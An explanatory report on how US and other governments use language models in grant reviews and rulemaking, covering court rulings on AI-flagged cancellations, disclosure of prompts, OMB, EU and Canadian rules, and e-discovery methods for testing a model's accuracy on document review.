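Judge Christopher Cooper looked at seven of the articles HHS had cited in support. Two seemed to be entirely made up, and three others were not in the journals HHS had named. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", as quoted in Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

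That headline overstates the ruling. Cooper said the errors looked like a chatbot's, which is not a finding that HHS used one. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocks the department's new policy while the case continues and does not mention AI. HHS could obey it and go on using chatbots for its research. The department would still have been in trouble if an employee had invented the studies without AI, because an agency can't justify a policy with evidence that doesn't exist.

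Cooper accepted that HHS may form its own views on teen pregnancy, including whether to prevent it, but ruled that it cannot impose "unreasonable or unexplained" conditions on grant holders. He did not restore the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams, because he was unsure that the court had jurisdiction to do so, a reason K-12 Dive also reports. As in the humanities case, the plaintiffs found it easier to show that the government had acted unlawfully than to get the money back.

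### The missing records

A judge can test an agency's explanation only by seeing what the agency looked at. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), courts review the "whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. Courts don't accept reasons that lawyers think of later.

The government first gave McMahon 27 documents, all from NEH. They did not show who had chosen the grants or how, and they contained nothing about keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025, she ordered the government to complete the record and let the plaintiffs seek evidence from everyone involved in the decisions. The government then produced about 3,700 more. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the first set as complete.

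The plaintiffs won a temporary order in 2025, before anyone had told the court about ChatGPT. NEH's leaders might not have been able to tell the court, because McDonald didn't know where the rationales came from. If people outside an agency make its decision, even the agency's complete files can lack the most important documents.

Some of the messages are permanently lost. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. McMahon criticized this but imposed no penalty. The plaintiffs had won without the messages, and they couldn't prove that anyone had deleted them to hide evidence.

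### Do prompts belong in the record?

McMahon listed the use of AI tools among the things missing from the first set of documents, but she did not rule that every prompt belongs in every record. In this case, ChatGPT's answers belonged in the record because Fox had copied them into the spreadsheets as reasons. The prompt did too, because without it a judge reading "Yes" would not know whether Fox had asked if a project promoted DEI or only if it related to DEI "at all".

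There is a reasonable case for keeping some exchanges with a model confidential. Agencies can usually withhold drafts and internal advice, because employees speak more frankly when they don't expect their half-formed ideas to be quoted in court. An official who asks a chatbot for the best objections to a proposal is doing something similar. If every such question could become public, officials might stop asking, or ask from a personal account, which would leave the agency with no record. Filing every exchange would also make the few important ones harder to find.

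This argument is much weaker for a prompt that decides cases. Fox put the same question to ChatGPT about 1,162 grants, so his prompt worked more like a written rule than a private thought. Disclosing ChatGPT's answers also won't make them less frank. An agency could therefore disclose the final prompt, the text the model received and the answers, while keeping its earlier experiments private. But it could then try ten prompts, use the one that flagged the most grants, and disclose only that one.

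The courts have not settled where to draw this line. The two sides in the humanities case argued over what the government could withhold, but in February 2026 a judge called the remaining dispute "piddling" and urged them to move on, according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*. In March, the judge let the scholarly groups repost videos of the DOGE officials' testimony because it concerned "public officials acting in their official capacities".

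### Regulations drafted with AI

The duty to explain a decision is even more demanding when an agency writes a regulation. The US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which draws on ProPublica's reporting, quotes him as saying, "We don't even need a very good rule". He wanted one that was "good enough". One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

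The plan addresses a real problem, since writing a complex rule can take years. Much of the text is also routine. A presenter reportedly told staff that most of the introductory explanation in the department's rules was "word salad" and that Gemini could produce it.

A final rule often runs to hundreds of pages, in which the agency has to justify its choices and respond to public comments on its proposal. Ascher (2026) warns in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that courts check this explanation closely for factual and logical errors. The department may therefore have to defend in court the text that a presenter dismissed as word salad. Ascher thinks AI could greatly help the people who write rules, but he objects to letting it do most of the deciding.

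Former federal officials have also warned that courts may overturn rules because of how agencies used AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports a concern that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. An official who didn't work out the reasons for a rule may struggle to answer questions about them. Zerzan's remarks could hurt the department further, because anyone who challenges one of its AI-drafted rules is likely to quote them.

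These are still mostly predictions, partly because few people are in a position to sue. To challenge a rule over improper use of AI, they would first have to know that the agency had used it. The law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies don't disclose this for particular rules and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed (abstract in *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The "presumption of regularity" makes a challenge harder still, because courts assume officials have done their work properly unless someone produces evidence that they haven't. The humanities scholars got their evidence about ChatGPT after a judge ordered the government to hand over its files. Someone fighting a regulation might need evidence from the agency's files before a judge would order the agency to release them.

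## What rules already apply to agencies that use models this way?

Courts examine an agency's reasons only after someone harmed by a decision sues. The United States, the European Union and Canada also have rules that apply while an agency is preparing or using a model. The American and Canadian rules are government instructions to its own departments, while the European rules are laws that people can enforce in court.

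To compare these rules, imagine a grants office that uses a language model to review its existing awards. The model flags 300 of them, and an official approves the list for cancellation. Some of the money went to individual scholars and some to museums.

### The American memorandum

The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, issued it on April 3, 2025, the day Fox finished sending the humanities cancellations. The memo gave agencies a year to put the main safeguards in place. It covers AI that anyone uses on an agency's behalf, so a visiting DOGE team would not be exempt.

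Those safeguards are required only for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the model's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of several interests, such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing "and other programs". The definition covers any "individual or entity", which includes museums as well as scholars.

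OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One covers applications for critical federal benefits and decisions about whether people remain eligible. Another covers limits on the reach of protected speech. Research and arts grants are not on the list, though OMB says the list is incomplete.

| Safeguard | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the tool in a way that reflects real use. If the agency can't inspect the model, it can send it queries and study the answers |
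| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, costs, data quality and possible effects on civil rights. A colleague who did not develop the tool reviews this, and an official signs to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Check for poor performance and unlawful effects after launch |
| Training | Train the people who act on the output |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability that suit the use |
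| Appeal | Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the tool. The requirements are sensible, and the testing rule would be easy to follow with a chatbot, since staff could label a hundred grants themselves and compare their labels with the chatbot's. But OMB sets no minimum accuracy or sample size. It also doesn't require agencies to tell people that a model was involved, and few people will appeal against the use of a model they don't know about.

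### Waivers, pilots and the "principal basis" test

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that applying it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, the people affected should be able to opt out.

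The phrase "a principal basis" gives agencies the most room to avoid the high-impact label. OMB states that a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, but adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result. Because the phrase says "a" and not "the", a decision can have several principal bases, so an agency shouldn't be able to avoid the label just by showing that the official had other reasons too.

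The agency applies this test to itself. OMB also notes that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a scholar couldn't sue the grants office for skipping its impact assessment.

### Changes since 2025

The White House list of OMB memoranda includes no memo amending or replacing M-25-21 up to late June 2026, and Kupor still treated it as controlling in August. A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), added terms to contracts for language models and requires agencies to give employees a way to report outputs that break the administration's principles against ideological bias. These rules address bias in the model, but they would not help when an official asks it a leading question.

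An order of September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so a search for newer federal rules may need both terms. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* reports that the new term has the same legal definition for now and that agencies don't have to reissue older documents. The renaming therefore doesn't change M-25-21.

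### How agencies classify their own tools

Most civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The combined inventory for 2025 contains about 3,600 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies classed 12% as high-impact. They overrode the presumption that another 110 were high-impact, often because they thought the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be "really hard to tell" whether an output is the principal basis. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

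FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services listed nearly 450 uses of AI and classed two as high-impact, neither yet in operation. Both involve checking people's identity or eligibility. The department also plans to have generative AI "do the first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for health scholarships. It did not list that tool even as presumed high-impact, though a low first score could cost someone a scholarship.

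FedScoop reported that one of the department's divisions has already deployed a tool from Palantir to find grants that conflict with the president's orders on DEI. The tool's use is very similar to the imaginary grants office, and the department does not class it as high-impact. Outsiders can't tell whether that classification is right without knowing what text the tool reads and what officials do with the results.

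Agencies have a fair reason not to label every use of AI high-impact, because fully assessing every summary and search would leave staff less time for the tools that can do real damage. The government's personnel office thinks some agencies have been too cautious, and Kupor concludes that screening job applicants with AI is usually not high-impact. But his conditions are demanding. The official must review the record independently and be able to reach the same result without the AI, and the agency must check samples for accuracy.

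Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly influence the outcome and still be exempt from the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The trials with caseworkers and doctors support this objection, because participants often followed bad advice even though they gave the final answer. Careful review also requires staff, and an IT official at the Agriculture Department has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after job cuts, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

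### Missed deadlines and withheld assessments

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards or switch off their high-impact tools. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed tools. It also moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which made them exempt, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The State Department provided no information about an appeal process for two of its tools.

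The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory months late. Its border agency downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased its earlier risk information, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. At the IRS, an inspector general examined five high-impact uses and found that two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. Four of the five had no records of data quality testing, although staff said they had done it.

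The public can't easily judge the assessments that do exist. In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and another group asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for records about its use of AI to assess chemicals. EPA found its final impact assessments for high-impact tools but refused to release them, citing the protection for internal deliberations. The groups announced an appeal on September 15, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

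EPA could argue that staff complete each assessment before the decision to deploy the tool, as that protection requires. But the official who accepted the risk must also sign the final assessment, which makes it look more like a record of the decision. Some of its contents, such as test results and costs, are facts rather than advice. OMB's M-25-21 doesn't settle the dispute, because it requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers and overridden presumptions but not the assessments.

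### Europe's rule on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

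In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Ruling otherwise would have left a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have been responsible for the decision.

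In that case one organization produced the score and another used it, whereas a grants office does both. The reasoning should still make it harder to rely on a reviewer's token signature. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities likewise expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

Even if the official reads every file, scholars keep some rights under the GDPR. They can ask for a copy of their personal data, which the court decided in 2017 includes an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper. A model's rationale about a scholar's project is quite similar to those comments. Museums don't have these rights, because the GDPR doesn't protect information about organizations as such.

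The United Kingdom has moved away from Article 22 with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally allows significant automated decisions but sets stricter limits for sensitive data such as health or religion. Organizations must tell people about these decisions and let them contest them. From December 10, 2026, Australia is due to require organizations to explain in their privacy policies when a program uses personal information to make a significant decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. That duty would apply even if an official signed the decision, but a scholar couldn't learn from a general statement in a privacy policy what happened to a particular grant.

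### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems. A public body that uses one will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. It will also have to tell people that it is using the system on them. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

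The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke "essential public assistance benefits and services". The Act gives examples such as unemployment and housing support, so a grant to edit Roman laws almost certainly doesn't count. The list also includes tools that help judges interpret facts and law, but it has no general category for agencies that review regulations, contracts or public records. Most of the reviews in the United States would therefore probably not be covered.

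A listed system can also be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exception resembles the American "principal basis" test, but it excludes systems that profile people, meaning that they use people's data to evaluate things like their behavior or reliability. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

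These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them, National Law Review reports. The new date for the listed uses is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

The Act's transparency duties did start on August 2, 2026, as COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* points out. They mainly concern chatbots, deepfakes and AI-written text published to inform the public, and a cancellation letter to one museum doesn't fall into any of these categories.

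### Canada's directive

Canada comes closest to regulating the kind of review in the example. Its rules cover systems that only make recommendations, so a person's signature does not exempt the review.

Before using a system, a Canadian government department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This places the project at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards it needs. According to the Government of Canada, only a new assessment can lower the level; adopting the safeguards does not.

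In Canada, outside experts must review any system at the second level or above. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they can come from other parts of government, universities, civil society groups or companies. In the United States, the independent reviewer works for the agency. At Canada's two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

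The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to tell people in plain language, before a decision, that a system will make all or part of it. Afterwards, the department must give them "a meaningful explanation" of how and why it reached the result. Departments must also publish the final results of their impact assessments. These results do not disclose everything about a system, but a Canadian group would not have to start with a dispute like PEER's with EPA.

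### The grants office in each place

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply? | The safeguards apply if the model's output is a principal basis for cancelling | Article 22 applies to scholars if the approval is a formality; the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply | Yes, because the model makes recommendations |
| Before the review | Testing and an internal impact assessment | A legal basis for the automated decision, and often a data protection assessment | A published impact assessment, usually with outside review |
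| What recipients learn | No duty to mention the model | Scholars can ask for their data and the logic behind the decision | Notice beforehand and an explanation afterwards |
| How they can object | Human review, "when appropriate" | Scholars can complain to a regulator or sue | Whatever appeals the program already offers |

In the United States, whether the safeguards apply depends on how the official used the list of 300. If the official read only the labels and rationales, the model's output was the main basis for each cancellation, and the office should have applied every safeguard. If the official read all 300 applications and could justify each cancellation from the file, the office could skip the safeguards. But the office itself decides which of these happened. Since grants are not on OMB's list of presumed uses, it may not even have to write down why it thinks the safeguards don't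 apply.

A European office that approved the list without reading the files would need a law allowing it to automate decisions on the scholars' awards, and such laws can be narrow. Germany's general administrative procedure act, for example, allows fully automated decisions only where the authority has no discretion, which is rarely true of cancelling a research grant. The office could cancel the museums' awards from the same spreadsheet without breaching Article 22. Scholars and museums could both still challenge the cancellations under ordinary administrative law.

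The Canadian office couldn't avoid the rules by having an official sign the decision or by pointing out that the recipient was a museum. It could still underestimate the harm in its questionnaire and avoid outside review by being rated at the lowest level. That rating would be hard to defend, especially once the office had published its answers, because a scholar can lose a year's work and a museum can lose its staff when a grant is cancelled.

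All these rules also depend on someone recognizing that the office is using an AI system. A department that buys software has a contract and a project manager, but an employee can paste 300 descriptions into a chatbot in an afternoon without either. HUD's public inventory didn't include SweetREX, a much larger project. In August 2026, the US National Archives advised that agencies need not keep records of AI used for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). A prompt that selects grants to cancel hardly qualifies, but the employee who typed it may be the first person to decide whether it does.

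## What procedures would make such a review defensible?

The Office of Management and Budget requires US agencies to test their high-impact AI tools, but it doesn't specify how many documents to check or how many errors are too many. Lawyers have worked on these questions for more than a decade. In a large US lawsuit, each side must search its own files for documents the other side has requested, and lawyers have argued about how to prove that a computer search found them. Their methods, along with proposals from administrative law specialists, cover every stage of a review, starting before anyone writes a prompt.

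### Should the agency use a model at all?

In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, draws a test from the humanities-grant ruling: agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work.

He explains the test more fully in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). If checking a model's answer would take about as much effort as doing the work, the agency shouldn't ask for the answer. For example, a government lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule fits one particular court decision. Checking that the rule fits every relevant decision would be much harder, because the lawyer would have to search the case law again.

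Ascher also wants agencies to limit their use of a model to what their staff have time to check. If three specialists can properly read 60 grant files a week, the agency shouldn't act on more than 60 flags a week, however quickly the model produces them.

He is unsure whether summaries of public comments pass the test, since staff might have to read all the comments to know what a summary left out. He suggests trying the model on comments the agency has already analyzed and comparing the results. A grants office could do the same with past decisions.

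The word "meaningfully" makes Ascher's test difficult to apply. The caseworkers in Los Angeles could have said they reviewed every suggestion, yet they followed many of the wrong ones. Ascher acknowledges that officials with enough time may still approve whatever the model writes. An agency therefore needs measurements as well as a promise to review.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has been more cautious about what models should do. Its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023) encourages agencies to use these tools to look for outdated or redundant rules, typing errors, wrong cross-references and overlapping standards. It expressly excludes harder tasks, such as identifying rules to eliminate to reduce burdens on business, because the risks and benefits were still unclear. Two years later,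 DOGE built SweetREX to identify rules to eliminate.

Even for the simpler tasks, ACUS recommends that agencies train the staff who use a tool and that decision-makers carefully assess the output before relying on it. It also says agencies should evaluate a tool before approving it and regularly afterwards, and if the tool's analysis influences a new rule, they should explain how. The principles are sensible, but ACUS gives no sample sizes or error limits, so an agency could claim to follow them after very little testing.

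### Which decisions should people keep?

The agency's lawyers first have to confirm that the agency may take the action, and on what ground. In the humanities case, DOGE had no authority to cancel grants, and a better prompt wouldn't have changed that.

Administrative law also limits how officials can delegate their powers. When Congress gives an agency a power, it must include an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests applying similar limits when people delegate decisions to AI. The paper is about regulating AI companies, but the idea suits document review well. An official who asks a model whether a grant relates to "DEI" without defining the term gives it no principle to follow, so the model ends up deciding what the rule means.

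Under a related doctrine, the government may enlist help from private people and companies but may not give them unsupervised governmental authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). It is unclear how a court would apply this to a chatbot, since the company that makes it doesn't choose which grants to review. The distinction between help and unsupervised authority is still useful for an agency to apply to its own reviews.

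Some questions can't be answered from the documents alone. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation describes asking ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. ChatGPT confidently recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. A model can summarize the studies behind such a limit, but somebody also has to decide how large a margin of safety the public should have, and voters can't hold a model responsible for that choice.

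In a grant review, the agency's officials should likewise decide what the category means, which kind of mistake is worse, and how many mistakes they will tolerate. They should also make any final decision against a grant holder and decide whether unusual circumstances justify an exception. An official who only restates the model's rationale is still relying on the model, as Kupor's memo on hiring points out.

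A model can still do much of the work. Caputo notes that relying on someone else's expertise is often wise, and Congress does it constantly. Once officials have settled a definition, a model may apply it to thousands of files more consistently than tired employees would. The agency can test whether the model applies it accurately.

### Writing the definition and setting the limits

In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe how to run such a test. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they have an interest in courts accepting it. But their statistics are standard, and they apply the same tests to human reviewers.

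They recommend a prompt as specific as the instructions a law firm would write for its own reviewers. Specialists try it on a small, varied set of documents, read the model's answers and reasons, and revise the wording where the model goes wrong. For a grants office, the most useful examples to add to the prompt are borderline ones, each with an explanation of why it falls inside or outside the category.

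Ascher also advises staff to write prompts that don't suggest the answer officials want, and to ask the model to consider objections and mark uncertain cases. Staff should also ask the same question more than once, or reword it slightly, to see whether the answer changes.

Next, qualified people label a validation sample, a random set of documents used to measure the model's errors. They label it without seeing the model's answers. The sample must exclude the documents that staff used to improve the prompt, or the model will look more accurate than it is. Ahmadia and colleagues also quote advice that the person who writes the prompt should neither label the sample nor see it.

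After the blind labeling, the specialists review the cases where they and the model disagree, and may change their labels. Staff log every change. The specialists can then correct real mistakes, and the log shows how far the model influenced them.

The sample may have to be larger than people expect. Lawyers often cite 385 documents as enough to estimate recall to within five percentage points, but Ahmadia and colleagues explain that this figure counts only documents that belong in the category. If only one grant in ten belongs, the agency would need a random sample of about 3,850 grants. A small agency may have to accept a much rougher estimate and say so.

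The agency should write down its error limits before the test. Ahmadia and colleagues reject a single target for every lawsuit, because missing a document matters more in some cases than in others. In a dispute over insulin prices, a New Jersey judge accepted a company's commitment to aim for recall of at least 70%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). A minimum for recall protects people who are looking for documents, but an agency that might cancel grants also needs a limit on false positives.

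Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to leave room to renegotiate the limits if the documents turn out to be difficult. This is reasonable in a lawsuit, where the other side has to agree. An agency reviewing its own grants would need no one else's agreement, so it could relax any limit that its model failed to meet.

### Running the model and keeping records

The agency should give the model the whole application and find out which parts the software can't read. In a grant file, the budget may be a spreadsheet or a bad scan, and the review may depend on it.

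A 2026 lawsuit offers a model for the records. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, authors are suing a technology company that they say trained its language models on pirated books. The two sides agreed on detailed rules for using AI to search their files, and a federal judge in California approved them in July. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the main terms. A side that uses AI must disclose:

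- the name and version of the model;
- how it chose the documents to give the model;
- the kinds of document it left out, and how it reviewed those instead;
- every prompt, with any later change marked up and sent within three business days.

Each side must also keep logs of how its prompts and settings changed. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, Twigger, a lawyer who specializes in such searches, stresses that no federal rule required any of this. She said her first reaction was that she would never have agreed to it. She also foresees a practical problem because AI products update so often that a team could be using a different version almost every day.

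Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing again if the model, the prompt or the set of documents changes substantially. An agency can avoid some retesting by using one version of the model for the whole review. Ascher also wants officials to see the prompt alongside the answers, which McDonald could not do with the humanities list.

### Finding out what the search missed

People tend to overestimate how much a search has found. In a 1985 experiment that Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experienced lawyers thought their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%.

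Lawyers now use an elusion test to check for relevant documents that a search missed. They read a random sample of the documents the search did not flag. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

Suppose reviewers read a sample of 300 unflagged documents and find no misses. If 1% of all unflagged documents were misses, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, which divides three by the sample size, gives nearly the same limit. For 150 documents with no misses, the limit would be 2%.

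An elusion rate (the share of unflagged documents that are relevant) of 1% allows about 100 misses in 10,000 unflagged documents. Recall would then be 90% if the search correctly flagged 900 documents, but could be as low as 50% if it correctly flagged only 100. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 2% of half a million documents are relevant. The elusion rate is 0.67%, but estimated recall is about 67%, and true recall could be anywhere from 41% to 83%.

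The elusion test can also miss human mistakes. In many searches, software ranks the documents and people read the highest-ranked ones. The test samples only the unread documents, so it can't catch a relevant document that a reader wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented search of five million documents.

| | Read and accepted | Read and rejected | Never read |
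|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Size of sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who sampled only the unread documents would assume that the readers had made no mistakes. Recall would then seem to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With samples from all three groups, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

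The article's author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who usually want stricter checks on the companies they sue. But something similar happened in a real test by the law firm Redgrave, which Cameron examines in *Gen AI TAR*. A team of 24 people used ranking software to search 45,004 documents from an opioid company. Their elusion test suggested that they had found 100% of the relevant documents, but a random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%.

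Judges in the insulin case and in a case against Uber have rejected plans that relied on an elusion test alone, according to ACEDS. An agency should therefore sample the flags its staff rejected as well as the documents the model never flagged. It should also account for relevant documents lost in any earlier filtering. If a keyword search finds half of the relevant documents and a model then finds 70% of those, the review has found only 35%.

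Courts don't always make companies disclose these figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* in June 2026, a California judge treated a generative AI tool like the older software and allowed LinkedIn to filter its files with keywords first. She refused to order LinkedIn to reveal its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific fault in what they received. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) welcomes the ruling. But the question isn't settled. According to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, another order in the same district two days later required a sample.

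LinkedIn's approach would suit a grants office poorly. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit have lawyers and thousands of documents to search for gaps, but a scholar with one cancellation letter can't identify a fault in a review of a thousand grants. The agency should therefore publish its error rates without waiting for someone to prove they are bad.

### The decision, the letter and the published figures

When a model flags a grant, a specialist should read the file and decide whether the flag is right. The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed to a similar check for sensitive documents, with a person confirming each decision about lawyers' confidential communications. Ascher would also have senior staff review cases where a mistake could do serious harm.

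Grant holders should then receive the specific reason and a chance to reply before the agency decides, as due process often requires when officials take away something a person is entitled to. Torkin Manes, a Canadian law firm, likewise counts procedural fairness among the existing legal checks on officials who use AI to decide cases. Replies also improve accuracy because, as Caputo notes, the people a decision affects often know things the agency doesn't, such as changes to a project's plans since the application.

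ACUS wants agencies to disclose whether and how they used such tools. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest reporting each estimate with its margin of error and sample size. The agency should also report its override rate and the number of decisions it withdrew after people replied.

If the errors exceed the limit, the review has to stop. The agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems* requires the two sides to meet and take corrective measures if the elusion rate is above 3%. Ahmadia and colleagues would then repeat the test, because changing the prompt may not have solved the problem.

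### A review of 1,000 grants

Suppose an agency has 1,000 active grants to museums and archives. By law, the money can pay for repairs but not for new buildings, and auditors have found that two grants paid for new buildings. The agency's lawyers confirm that it may end a grant for this reason.

Staff define new construction as work that adds enclosed floor space. They give the model borderline examples. Rebuilding a burned wing at its old size is a repair, while a shed for storing paintings is new construction. Officials require the model to find at least 80% of the construction projects in a validation sample and wrongly flag no more than 10% of the others.

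Staff develop the prompt on 40 files, five of which involve construction. Two specialists then separately read 200 files chosen at random from the rest and find 20 construction projects. The model flags 18 of them, but also 36 of the 180 other grants, mostly for new roofs and heating systems. That is 20%, twice the limit, so the agency doesn't go ahead. If it had used this prompt on all 1,000 grants and sent letters to everyone the model flagged, about 180 of the 270 letters would have been wrong.

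Staff add roofs and heating systems to the examples. Because staff have studied the errors in the first sample, the specialists label a fresh 200 files. This time the model finds 18 of 19 construction projects and wrongly flags 9 of the other 181 grants, or 5%. It passes, but with only 19 projects in the sample, its true recall could be as low as about 74%.

The model then reads the remaining 560 applications in full and flags 78. Staff mix these with 78 unflagged files and give them all to specialists without the labels. The specialists confirm 53 of the flags, reject 25, and find no misses among the unflagged files. By the rule of three, the model could still have missed nearly 4% of the 482 grants it didn't flag, or about 18. The agency accepts this risk because a missed grant would only stay funded until the next audit.

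Including the projects that people found in the earlier samples, the agency now has 97 grants to question. It sends each museum a letter that quotes the budget line, explains how the agency found it, and gives the museum 30 days to reply. Twelve museums show that they dropped the building project or paid for it with other money. For the other 85, an official decides whether to end the grant or let the museum spend the money on repairs.

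The agency publishes the results of both tests, including the failed one. It also reports that specialists rejected 25 of 78 flags, or 32%. This override rate is more informative than most, because the specialists didn't know which files the model had flagged.

These procedures require a lot of reading. The table compares the workload with that of a review of 20,000 grants in which the model makes errors at the same rates and specialists check 300 unflagged files.

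| Files that people read in full | 1,000 grants | 20,000 grants |
|---|---|---|
| While developing the prompt | 40 | 40 |
| For two validation samples, with two readers per file | 800 | 800 |
| Flagged by the model | 78 | About 2,740 |
| Unflagged, as a check | 78 | 300 |
| Total readings | 996 | About 3,880 |

A specialist could have read all 1,000 grant files once with almost the same effort. Even if the first prompt had passed, the total would have been about 650 readings. By Ascher's test, an agency with 1,000 grants should probably have people read them. With 20,000 grants, the model would save about four fifths of the reading, because the validation samples don't need to grow with the number of files.

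### Cost and delay

Safeguards on this scale often remove the reason for using a model in a small review, but a large review can still produce savings after careful testing. In Redgrave's study, one lawyer spent 18 hours on the AI review, while the human team spent 1,123 hours on theirs.

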